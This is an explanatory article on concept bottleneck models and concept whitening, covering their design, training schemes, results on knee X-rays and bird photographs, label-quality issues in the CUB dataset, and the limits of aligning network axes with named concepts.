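# Concept bottleneck models: training neural networks to predict through human-named concepts

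## What a concept bottleneck is

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction in two steps. It first estimates a list of properties that people chose and named beforehand, such as "wing is black" for a photograph of a bird or "bone spur" for an X-ray of a knee. It then predicts the final answer, the bird's species or the severity of the arthritis, from those estimates alone. Each property is called a concept, meaning something about the input that a person can name and check, and the whole list is called the concept set. The model has a "bottleneck" because a photograph contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, but the last step receives only the concept values, of which there are perhaps a hundred.

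Most image classifiers have no such narrow point. Engineers train them end to end. A neural network (a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable weights) takes in pixels and outputs a label, and training adjusts all the weights together until the labels come out right. The numbers computed in between have no agreed meaning. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which gave the design its present name, begins with a radiologist who works with such a network. She might want to know whether a severe grade came from a narrow joint space, or what the grade would be if she told the model that the supposed bone spur was an artefact. An end-to-end network gives her no way to find out either.

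### The two parts

Write x for the input, c for the true values of the k concepts, and y for the correct answer. A hat marks a prediction. The concept predictor g maps the input to predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f maps those values to the answer, so that

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The label predictor f receives only ĉ as input. Training both parts requires examples labeled with concepts as well as answers, which are often expensive to obtain. After training, the model needs only x.

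The two parts usually differ greatly in size. The concept predictor is mostly a large pretrained network, called the backbone, with k outputs at its end. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) describes the label predictor as any interpretable model, typically a linear layer or a decision tree. Any transparency the design offers is therefore in the second step. A bottleneck model can show how "wing is black" contributed to the predicted species, but how it gets from pixels to "wing is black" is as opaque as in any other network. Even the second step can be hard to interpret. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for it on their knee X-rays, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, includes the opacity of the step from concepts to answer.

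The output of each step is scored separately. Concept accuracy is how often the predicted concepts are right, and task accuracy is how often the final answer is right.

Designs also differ in what g passes to f. With a hard concept, the model computes a probability for "wing is black", rounds it to 0 or 1, and passes on the result. With a soft concept, it passes on the probability itself or the logit, the unbounded score that the model would otherwise convert into a probability. Rounding turns both 0.55 and 0.99 into 1, whereas a soft concept keeps the difference. That difference can help the label predictor, but it also allows leakage, in which a concept value carries information beyond the named concept.

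### A bird classifier with three concepts

Suppose a toy model has to tell apart a crow, an oystercatcher and a common tern using the concepts "wing is black", "bill is red" and "belly is white". A crow has only the black wing, an oystercatcher has all three properties, and a tern has the red bill and white belly but grey wings. The label predictor is linear. For each species, it multiplies every concept value by a fixed weight and adds the products, then predicts the species with the highest total. With invented weights, the calculation could look like this:

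| Species | wing is black | bill is red | belly is white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Oystercatcher | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Common tern | −3 | +2 | +2 |

Now a photograph of an oystercatcher comes in, taken in glare that washes out the dark wing. The concept predictor outputs 0.2 for the black wing, 0.9 for the red bill and 0.9 for the white belly. The totals are

- tern: (−3 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.9) + (2 × 0.9) = −0.6 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.0
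- oystercatcher: 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.0
- crow: 0.4 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −3.2

and the model outputs "tern". Anyone can read the reason off the sum. Bill and belly added 1.8 points each to the tern's total, and the low wing value took away only 0.6.

A birdwatcher looking at the same photograph sees that the wing is black. She replaces 0.2 with 1, leaves the other concept values unchanged, and reruns the label predictor. The tern's score falls to 0.6, the oystercatcher's rises to 2.8, and the crow's ends at −1.6, so the prediction becomes "oystercatcher". Researchers call this edit a test-time intervention. It doesn't require retraining the model or rerunning the concept predictor.

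Because the sum is linear, she could have calculated the effect in advance. Raising one concept value by 0.8 changes each species' total by 0.8 times its weight for that concept. With bill and belly fixed at 0.9, the two leading totals are equal when the wing value is 0.45, so any higher value gives "oystercatcher". This is an exact counterfactual about the model, of a kind that an ordinary classifier does not offer.

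The example also shows why concept accuracy and task accuracy can differ. After rounding, the model had two of the three concepts right on that photograph but still got the species wrong. It can also get a concept wrong and the species right. A tern with its belly in shadow might produce the values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4, which round to the wrong answer for the belly, but the tern score would still be higher, at 2.3 to 1.4.

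An intervention changes a number inside the model, so its effect on the prediction doesn't show what would happen if the property changed in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee. Swelling may go along with severe arthritis without causing it, so correcting the model's value for swelling could well make the predicted grade more accurate, while reducing the swelling itself would not cure the arthritis.

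### Probes and auxiliary losses

Two other techniques also attach named concepts to a neural network, and it is easy to mistake either of them for a bottleneck.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a finished model to see whether a concept can be read from them. Suppose an ordinary bird classifier has just two internal numbers, one tracking wing colour and the other whether there is sea in the background, and its answer depends only on the sea. A probe for "wing is black" would score perfectly, even though the wing plays no part in the answer. Koh and colleagues therefore treat a probe's accuracy as "necessary but not sufficient" for interpreting a model through concepts. They add that even when some combination of activations predicts a concept well, nobody knows how to change the activations so that only this concept changes, which makes it hard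 to test whether the concept matters to the output.

The other technique is an auxiliary concept loss. The network has two outputs that branch from a shared body, one for the concepts and one for the answer, and training penalises errors on both. The design is c ← x → y, whereas a bottleneck is x → c → y. The concept labels may well improve what the shared body learns. Koh and colleagues found that such networks had task accuracy comparable to that of their bottleneck models. But the network doesn't use its concept predictions to compute the answer, so if the birdwatcher set "wing is black" to 1, the species output would stay at "tern".

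In some intermediate designs, a network predicts the concepts and then computes its answer from both the concepts and the raw input, (x, c) → y. The direct path from the input is a side channel, a route to the answer that bypasses the named concepts. Editing a concept has some effect on the answer, but Koh and colleagues point out that the side channel may carry its own version of the same concept, in which case the edit doesn't isolate that concept's effect.

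Extracting concepts from a trained network has some advantages over building a bottleneck. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020), which presents an extraction method, notes that a bottleneck requires a concept set fixed in advance and concept labels for all of the training data. Extraction takes less computation and can help identify which concepts a task requires. Other networks form their own concepts during training from the task labels alone. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, class these as unsupervised and the bottleneck as supervised. Unsupervised networks need no concept labels, but people must work out what each concept means.

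### From attribute classifiers to the 2020 revival

The two-step idea is older than the name "concept bottleneck". Computer-vision researchers had called the intermediate properties "attributes", and Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, used them to judge whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 separate classifiers for properties such as "eyeglasses", "frowning" and "wavy hair", ran all of them on each face, and gave the two lists of scores to a final classifier. Paid online workers produced over 125,000 confirmed concept labels in about a month for less than $5,000. The attribute classifiers' accuracy ranged from 64% for wavy hair to above 95% for smiling.

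On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, the attributes alone reached 83.62%. Kumar and colleagues had also noticed that many cues to identity have no concise description in words. They therefore added "simile" classifiers, which score how closely a part of the face resembles the same part of a particular reference person. Attributes and similes together reached 85.29%, with almost a third fewer errors than the best earlier method. People scored 99.20% on the same pairs. (The system was not a strict bottleneck, since the verification step also used six measurements of head pose and image quality.)

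Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used concepts for a different purpose, to recognise an animal without any training photographs of it. Their attribute predictors learn from other animals, and a person then describes the new one by its attributes. Their data, published as *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (Institute of Science and Technology Austria, ISTA, 2009), contains 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each kind. In the toy example, somebody could fill in the tern's row from a field guide, and the system could then recognise terns. This is possible because different classes share concepts. For some years afterwards, bottleneck models were more popular for problems with few or no examples than for ordinary classification.

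In ordinary classification, end-to-end networks overtook models that predict through named properties. *Do We Really Need to Collect Millions of Faces* (2016) listed two end-to-end networks on Labeled Faces in the Wild: DeepFace at 97.35%, with 4 million training images, and FaceNet at 99.63%, with 200 million. *FaceNet* (2015) followed a test protocol that allows labelled data from outside the benchmark, while Kumar and colleagues tested under the benchmark's "image restricted" rules. The gap therefore reflects the amount of data as well as the absence of a bottleneck. Still, the impression took hold that a model had to give up accuracy to predict through named properties.

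Around 2018, bottlenecks began to reappear in deep networks for specific tasks such as diagnosing retinal disease, answering questions about images and retrieving similar pictures. Koh and colleagues then proposed a general method, in which a developer resizes one layer of an existing network to have one unit per concept and adds a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept's label. They tested it on knee X-rays and photographs of 200 bird species.

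### The claims for the design

The bottleneck's appeal depends on the claims that it reduces accuracy only slightly, that people can correct it, and that its explanations are based on what the model actually uses.

A concept bottleneck can reduce accuracy because the label predictor cannot use information that the concept set omits. A raven added to the toy classifier would have the same concepts as the crow (a black wing, no red bill and no white belly), so with hard concepts no label predictor could tell the two apart. How much accuracy a real model loses depends on how well its concept set covers the task. Koh and colleagues reported task accuracy close to that of standard networks, though some gap remained on the bird task.

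People can correct the model because some concepts are easier to judge than the answer. Many people who could not name a bird's species can see whether its wing is black. But a correction helps only if the model's version of the concept matches the person's. If the unit labelled "wing is black" has shifted towards representing something else during training, setting it to the true value may not help, or may make the answer worse. The 2020 evidence on corrections also came from simulations, in which a program substituted the correct labels from the dataset without a radiologist or birdwatcher taking part.

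The claim about explanations concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation states what determines the output. In one sense, a bottleneck with a linear label predictor is faithful by construction, since the weighted sum is the computation that produces the output. But people interpret the values in that sum by their concept names, which may not describe what the values respond to. If the value labelled "wing is black" also responded to sea in the background, the arithmetic in the toy example would still be correct, but a reader would take the wrong explanation from it. High concept accuracy does not rule this out because, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* points out, a network can classify every concept correctly while the units assigned to some concepts also carry information about others. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) applied after-the-fact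 interpretability methods and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

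## Three ways to train the original model, and how it scored

Whether a unit labelled "wing is black" represents that concept depends partly on how the model is trained. Koh and colleagues trained the same networks in three ways, which differ in the inputs used to train the label predictor and in whether errors in the final answer can change the concept predictor.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

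Training example i has an input xᵢ, a label cᵢⱼ for each concept j, and a correct answer yᵢ. L_C measures how far a predicted concept is from its label, and L_Y measures how far a predicted answer is from the correct one. For the birds, both are cross-entropy losses, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct value. For the X-rays, both are squared differences.

Independent training fits the two parts separately:

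g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f learns from the true concepts but receives predicted ones when the model is in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between training and testing, which tends to lower accuracy. However, the concepts stay closest to their human meaning.

Sequential training fits g in the same way and then fits f to the outputs of g:

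f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Now f can adapt to the mistakes of the concept predictor g, for example by giving less weight to a concept it often gets wrong. The answers still don't influence g.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

g and f minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

The weight λ sets how heavily joint training penalizes concept errors relative to errors in the final prediction. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary end-to-end network. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

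Between those extremes, the model can adjust its concept predictions to suit the task. The crow and the raven have identical concepts in the toy classifier. If f cannot tell them apart, the best it can do is give each a probability of one half, for a task loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per photograph. But if g gives "wing is black" a logit of 3 for crows and 5 for ravens, f can separate the species by the size of the logit. Both concept predictions are still correct after rounding, since the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99. The lower crow logit adds only about 0.04 to the concept loss, which λ = 0.01 reduces to 0.0004. Even at λ = 1, this would lower the total loss. Sequential training gives g no such incentive, because g is trained without the species labels.

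Koh and colleagues searched over λ and kept the value with the highest task accuracy among models that still predicted the concepts well. This gave λ = 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The formula adds up the losses of all the concepts, so the concept term equals 10 times the average concept loss for the ten X-ray concepts and 1.12 times the average for the 112 bird concepts. The effective weights therefore differ about ninefold, although the λ values differ a hundredfold. Margeloiu, who used the same two values, warned that results depend heavily on this choice.

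### Knee X-rays and bird photographs

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The 4,172 patients provide 36,369 data points, each covering one knee at one visit. The model predicts the knee's Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate the severity of the disease. Koh and colleagues put each patient's X-rays into only one of the training, validation and test sets, so no test patient appears in the training or validation data.

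The ten concepts are ordinal ratings of bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and sclerosis (hardened bone) at different places in the knee. The study had recorded 18, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight, including cysts, because at least 95% of the training X-rays did not show them. Adding them had lowered the bottleneck's accuracy. The study had also assessed most concepts only in participants with a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues set the missing values to zero, which made it nearly impossible to distinguish grades 0 and 1 using the concepts, so they merged the two and used a scale from 0 to 3. This task suits a bottleneck unusually well, since radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade.

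The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 images of 200 species. Each photograph is labeled for 312 yes-or-no concepts, and each label came from one online worker with no special knowledge of birds. The labels are noisy. For example, one worker might call a belly red where another chooses "rufous", a reddish brown.

Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird labels by majority vote. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph received the label "wing is black". They then removed concepts that fewer than ten species had, which left 112. The vote turns instance-level labels, given separately for each photograph, into class-level labels, which all photographs of a species share. The X-ray labels are instance-level, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept values.

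### What the majority vote does to the bird test

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defends the vote because the original labels are so noisy that voting improves overall performance, but cautions that it can harm fairness in some cases. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that the vote is only an approximation, since a bird may be partly hidden and males, females and young of one species can look different.

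Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the class-level labels agree with the original labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Among the labels the workers were certain of, agreement is still only 84%. In roughly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker saw the concept in the photograph but the species label marks it as absent.

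A model can therefore score 100% on concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its row of concepts, without examining the bird's individual features. A model that reproduced the workers' judgments of each photograph would score about 82%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a score well above 82% must come partly from cues to the species. This threshold is somewhat approximate, because some of the conflicts are workers' mistakes, and a more accurate observer would agree with the species labels more often than the workers did.

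The vote also makes the second step easier. Each species has its own row of 112 values, so a correct row always identifies the species, and in independent training the label predictor sees only 200 different inputs. Saralajew and colleagues tried the harder task of training classifiers to name the species from the original labels for each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, even though it received the workers' own labels instead of having to predict them from pixels. They treat this figure as a reference point and not as a ceiling, since a photograph can show differences in degree that a yes-or-no label loses. Still, Koh and colleagues' species accuracy of about 76% to 80% is higher than the original concept labels can explain. Researchers still use the 112 class-level concepts, as in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026).

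### The 2020 results

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image networks as the concept predictors, a ResNet-18 for the X-rays and an Inception-v3 for the birds. The label predictor for the birds was a single linear layer. The control, called the standard model, had the same layers, including the narrow one, but was trained only on the answers.

Errors on X-rays are root-mean-square errors, measured in steps of the 0-to-3 scale for the grade and in standard deviations for the concepts. Errors on birds are the share of wrong predictions. The standard model's concept errors come from linear probes.

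| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 0.175 | 0.093 |
| Standard without the narrow layer | 0.443 | – | 0.173 | – |
| Auxiliary concept loss | 0.425 | – | 0.162 | – |

On the X-rays, the sequential and joint bottlenecks had lower error than the standard model by about 0.02 of a grade, a small margin but larger than the variation between training runs. On the birds, all three bottlenecks did worse than the standard model. The joint bottleneck made 2.4 more errors per hundred photographs than the standard model, and the other two made six to seven more. Koh and colleagues concluded that there was no trade-off between task and concept accuracy, although their own plots show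 some trade-off on the birds. Later comparisons with other backbones and concept sets found different-sized gaps between bottleneck and standard models.

The standard models scored almost the same with and without the narrow layer, so reducing a layer to 10 or 112 units did not by itself hurt performance. The drop in accuracy on the birds came from training those units to match the concepts. Joint training recovered about two thirds of that drop, which could reflect better concept predictions, species information inside the concept values, or both. The table shows no sign that the joint bird model's concepts drifted from their intended meanings, since its concept error was slightly lower than the others'. However, the table would be unlikely to reveal such drift, because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so better species recognition also lowers concept error.

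Saralajew and colleagues found a clearer case with a network that scores each concept from a patch of the photograph 33 pixels wide, which makes it hard to recognise the whole bird. When they added the species loss, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting the species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. Koh and colleagues saw a comparable failure in their 2020 X-ray experiments when they set λ to 0.01. The predicted concepts were less well aligned with the true ones, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

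The joint model's error also depends on the form in which its label predictor receives the concepts. In the bird models it received logits, which are unbounded scores. When Koh and colleagues passed on probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, the error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. They suspected that squashing the scores makes the network harder to train. Probabilities also leave less room than logits for differences such as the one between the crow's 3 and the raven's 5.

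The bottleneck models predicted concepts much better than linear probes on the standard model. In the bird data, present concepts are far rarer than absent ones, so a model can keep its error low by mostly predicting "absent". The F1 score is more informative because it gives no credit for correct absences. It was 0.92 for the bottleneck and 0.77 for the probe. An end-to-end network evidently does not learn all of these concepts in a form that a linear probe can detect.

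On the X-rays, the sequential model also matched the standard model with only about a quarter of the training data. Whether this saves money depends on the price of labels, because a quarter of the images with eleven labels each (ten concepts and a grade) requires nearly three times as many labels as the full set with grades alone. Koh and colleagues argue that using fewer images with more labels can make sense in medicine, where a new training example may require an invasive procedure, but a doctor already looking at an image can add labels cheaply. On the birds, there was little such benefit. The joint and standard models were the most accurate at every data size, and the joint model was slightly ahead when data were scarce.

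### Birds on changed backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also tested whether a bottleneck protects a model from misleading cues. They built a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto pictures of places. They gave each species its own randomly chosen type of place for training, then shuffled the pairing for the test. Robins, for example, might all appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test.

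The standard model misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. If many species have black wings, then black wings appear against many backgrounds in the training set, and the background is a poor guide to the concept. The filter that removed concepts found in fewer than ten species helps, since a concept unique to one species would always have appeared with the same background.

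The bottlenecks' species error was still at least double what it had been on ordinary CUB, and their concept error also doubled, to about 0.07. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment. They stress that robustness depends on the concept set and the kind of shift, and they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

Later work supports their caution. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues tested designs on TravelingBirds with a complete and a reduced concept set, and a different design did best on the shuffled backgrounds with each set. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared bottleneck and ordinary classifiers on altered images from two datasets. The bottleneck changed where classifiers were sensitive but did not make them uniformly more robust. In *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), a design that models how concepts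 and labels depend on each other had the best accuracy on TravelingBirds, 58.4%, against 51.8% for the 2020 joint model.

### When a bottleneck should learn faster

To understand why a bottleneck could beat a standard model, as it did on the X-rays, Koh and colleagues analysed a case simple enough to solve. The input x has d independent, normally distributed components. The k concepts c are linear functions of x plus noise of variance σ_C², and the answer y is a linear function of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². The standard model is one linear regression from x to y. The independent bottleneck is two regressions, from x to c and from c to y, each fitted to its own n examples.

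The comparison concerns excess error, the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor from x. For large n, the standard regression has to estimate d coefficients from answers that contain both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n. In the bottleneck, the regression from x to c also estimates d coefficients for the combination of concepts that matters, but only the concept noise disturbs it, which adds about dσ_C²/n. The regression from c to y faces the answer noise but has only k coefficients to estimate, and it adds at most about kσ_Y²/n. Dividing the bottleneck's total by the standard model's gives the bound

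excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

The ratio is small when there are far fewer concepts than input dimensions and the concepts are much less noisy than the answer. With d = 1,000, k = 10, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. Swapping the two noise levels raises the bound to 0.91, and the advantage almost disappears.

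The assumptions favour the bottleneck. The answer depends on x only through the concepts, so the concept set is complete, and the bottleneck gets two sets of n examples while the standard model gets one. Both excess errors shrink towards zero as n grows, so the result describes how fast the models learn. With unlimited data, they would be equally accurate.

The formula fits the X-ray result only loosely. Ten concepts are few compared with the pixels of an X-ray, but it is less clear that the concept labels were cleaner than the grades. Two radiologists graded each X-ray, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, while a single radiologist rated every concept except joint-space narrowing.

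*Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2023) analyses the error of three-layer linear networks on new data. It shows that a bottleneck changes this error drastically compared with a standard network, whereas predicting the concepts alongside the answer does not. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) proves that a partial bottleneck, in which only some of the middle units have to match named concepts, generalises better than a strict one.

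## Concept whitening: one named concept per axis of a layer

Concept whitening, like a partial bottleneck, ties only some of a layer's units to named concepts, and the layer still uses all the others. Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced the method in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), the same year Koh and colleagues introduced their bottleneck.

A layer with d units turns each image into d numbers, which are its coordinates in a d-dimensional space with one axis per unit. In an ordinary network, information about airplanes may be spread over hundreds of axes, so researchers have to fit a linear probe after training to find an "airplane" direction. Chen and colleagues objected that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that such a direction exists, so they changed the layer during training to align chosen axes with chosen concepts.

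### Centring, decorrelating, rotating

Most image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract each unit's mean and divide by its standard deviation. A concept whitening layer replaces one of these. It does the same job and also removes the correlations between units. Let Z be a matrix whose n columns are the activations of n images, μ their mean and Σ their covariance matrix. The whitening step is

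ψ(Z) = W(Z − μ1ᵀ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Afterwards every unit has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two units are correlated. The condition on W leaves some freedom. If Q is a rotation (strictly, an orthogonal matrix, one with QᵀQ = I), then QᵀW meets the condition as well, because WᵀQQᵀW = WᵀW. Chen and colleagues use that freedom to attach the names. For each concept j they collect nⱼ example images, with activations Zⱼ, and look for the columns qⱼ of Q that solve

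maximise Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) qⱼᵀ ψ(Zⱼ) 1, subject to QᵀQ = I

The examples of concept j should score as high as possible, on average, on axis j, while all the axes stay at right angles to each other. With k concepts, the sum includes only the first k columns, so the remaining d − k axes just have to be perpendicular to the rest.

During training, ordinary batches adjust the network's weights for the task while Q stays fixed. After every twentieth batch, the concept examples adjust Q while the weights stay fixed. The concept examples therefore never train the layers below directly; they only determine the directions along which those layers' output is read. The examples can come from a separate dataset, so the main training images don't need the concept labels that a bottleneck model requires.

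In an image network, each unit outputs a grid of values, one per location in the picture. Chen and colleagues whiten across all locations. To get a single score per image, they take the largest value in each small neighbourhood and average these maxima.

### Why a rotation is not enough

A rotation preserves angles, so it cannot separate two concepts that lie in similar directions. Suppose a layer has two batch-normalised units with a correlation of 0.8. Airplane images average (1.2, 0.6) and bed images average (0.6, 1.2), so the angle between these averages is about 37°. If the first axis points along the airplane average, airplanes average 1.34 on it, but beds still average 1.07. Rotating the axes further would turn the first axis away from the airplane average.

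The cause is the shape of the whole cloud of images. It is long in the direction in which both units rise together, with a standard deviation of 1.34, and narrow in the direction in which they differ, with 0.45. Measured along those two directions, the airplane average is (1.27, 0.42) and the bed average is (1.27, −0.42). Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives (0.95, 0.95) and (0.95, −0.95). These are at right angles, so a 45° rotation puts the airplanes at (1.34, 0) and the beds at (0, 1.34). (The invented numbers make the angle exact. With real concepts it is usually only close.)

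Centring matters for the same reason. Adding 10 to every activation in the example shrinks the angle between the two original averages from 37° to about 3°.

### The 2020 experiments

Chen and colleagues started from four standard networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs in categories such as "airfield" and "bedroom". Their concepts were the 80 object names in MS COCO, a set of photographs with boxes drawn around objects, and they cropped out the boxed objects as examples. In each run they picked three concepts at random, replaced one normalisation layer and trained for one more pass through the data. The table gives the percentage of scenes for which the network's top guess was right, averaged over five runs and over different positions of the layer.

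| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

Raising the number of concepts from three to nine lowered accuracy by less than half a point. These results show that the layer can be added with little loss of accuracy, but they provide little evidence about whether the named concepts are enough for the task. W and Q are both invertible, so the layer passes on all the information it receives, and there was little reason to expect accuracy to fall.

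The more informative results concern the separation between concepts. With seven concepts in the 16th layer of ResNet18, Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the activations of images of different concepts, which is 1 for activations pointing the same way and 0 for activations at right angles. It averaged 0.05 with whitening and about 0.74 without. Relative to the similarity among images of the same concept, the figures were 0.35 with whitening and 0.94 without. The relative figure was 0.85 for a network trained with an auxiliary concept loss, so training units to tell concepts apart had hardly moved the concepts to different directions.

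They then scored each axis by AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher on the axis than a random image without it. Across 14 concepts, whitened axes generally had higher AUCs than directions found in ordinary networks after training. With whitening at the second layer, the AUC was 0.69 for "bed" and 0.82 for "airplane". At the 16th layer, it was 0.91 for "bed" and 0.99 for "airplane".

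An axis can still respond to things other than its named concept. At the second layer, the top images for "airplane" were pale objects on blue backgrounds, and those for "bed" had warm colours. Chen and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because it reveals the crude features from which the network builds a concept. But the features found depend on how images are scored. When they scored each image by the largest value in the grid, the second-layer "bed" axis seemed to respond to boundaries between colours instead. Even in deep layers, tents activated the "umbrella" axis, and a sunset ranked high on the "airplane" axis, perhaps because the network uses sky to detect airplanes.

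### An aligned layer is not a restricted one

Concept whitening aligns axes of a layer with named concepts but, unlike a bottleneck, does not restrict what passes through the layer. The 16th layer of ResNet18 has 512 axes, so with seven named concepts, the other 505 still feed into the prediction.

Chen and colleagues' medical example shows how much those axes can matter. They trained a network to recognise malignant skin lesions from 9,058 images, using two concepts recorded in the dataset, a patient under 20 and a lesion of at least 10 mm. Balanced accuracy was 72.26%, against 71.65% for the unmodified network. To measure an axis's importance, they shuffled its values among the test images and divided the new loss by the old one, so a score of 1 means no effect. The age axis scored about 1. The size axis mattered more than most, but about a quarter of the 512 axes mattered more than size.

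The most important axis had no named concept assigned to it. Its top ten images suggested that it tracked the border of the lesion, and doctors treat an irregular border as a stronger warning sign than size. This remains a guess because nobody had labelled borders in the dataset. Rudin told Duke Today, in *accurate neural network computer vision without black box* (2020), that the method had "revealed a shortcoming in the dataset". It did so because the layer was not a bottleneck. A strict bottleneck limited to age and size would probably have had poor accuracy and would not have pointed to the border.

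The same openness makes corrections difficult. In slides on the method, Chen, Bei and Rudin contrast their layer, which disentangles the concepts, with Koh and colleagues' model, which lets a doctor overrule it but doesn't disentangle them. A birdwatcher can't correct a concept by setting its whitened axis to 1, because no particular value on the axis means "present". Even if she found a suitable value, the other axes might still carry the old information.

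In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested whether each named axis carries information only about its own concept. They trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 6 to decide whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned one of the layer's eight axes with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left "is 3" unnamed. Most training runs aligned only one of the two axes well, so they examined a run in which both had an AUC above 0.9. That run passed all three of Chen and colleagues' checks, but a second network given the full grid of values from any single axis, named or not, could predict each of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy.

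The 95% is less striking than it sounds, since always answering "no" is right for about five digits in six. The answer also could not use everything the second network found, because the layers after the whitened one reduced each grid to a single number. The weights are stronger evidence of impurity. "Is 1" and "is 2" matter equally for deciding whether a digit is below 4, but the weight on the first axis was 0.874 and on the second 0.056. Someone reading those weights would conclude that whether a digit is a 2 barely affects the network's answer. Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons for the impurity. A single score summarises a whole grid of values, and two uncorrelated quantities can still carry a great deal of information about each other.

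### Beak and feathers

That second reason becomes important when concepts go together in the world. Whitening requires every pair of axes to be uncorrelated, but beaks and feathers usually appear in the same photographs. Take 1,000 invented photographs, of which 184 show both, 16 only a beak, 16 only feathers and 784 neither. The correlation between the two concepts is 0.9. Suppose a layer represents both perfectly, with one unit for each. After whitening, the rotation that maximises the objective gives these scores:

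| Photograph shows | Number | "Beak" axis | "Feathers" axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 184 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Beak only | 16 | 4.50 | −3.41 |
| Feathers only | 16 | −3.41 | 4.50 |
| Neither | 784 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

The axes are now uncorrelated, as required, but the "beak" axis equals 1.94 times the standardised beak value minus 1.22 times the standardised feather value, so it no longer measures beaks alone. A picture of a beak without feathers scores three times as high on it as one of an ordinary bird, and a picture of a feather pillow scores far below one of a car.

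AUC would not reveal the problem, because every photograph with a beak scores above every photograph without one, which gives the axis a perfect AUC of 1. But all four scores are different, so you can also tell from the "beak" value alone whether there are feathers. Predicting feathers from the true beak label would be correct for only 968 of the 1,000 photographs. A real network would keep training and might adapt, and cropped examples, such as a beak without the rest of the bird, would turn the axes differently, but the axes would still have to be uncorrelated. A bottleneck has no such constraint, so its units can be as correlated as the labels are.

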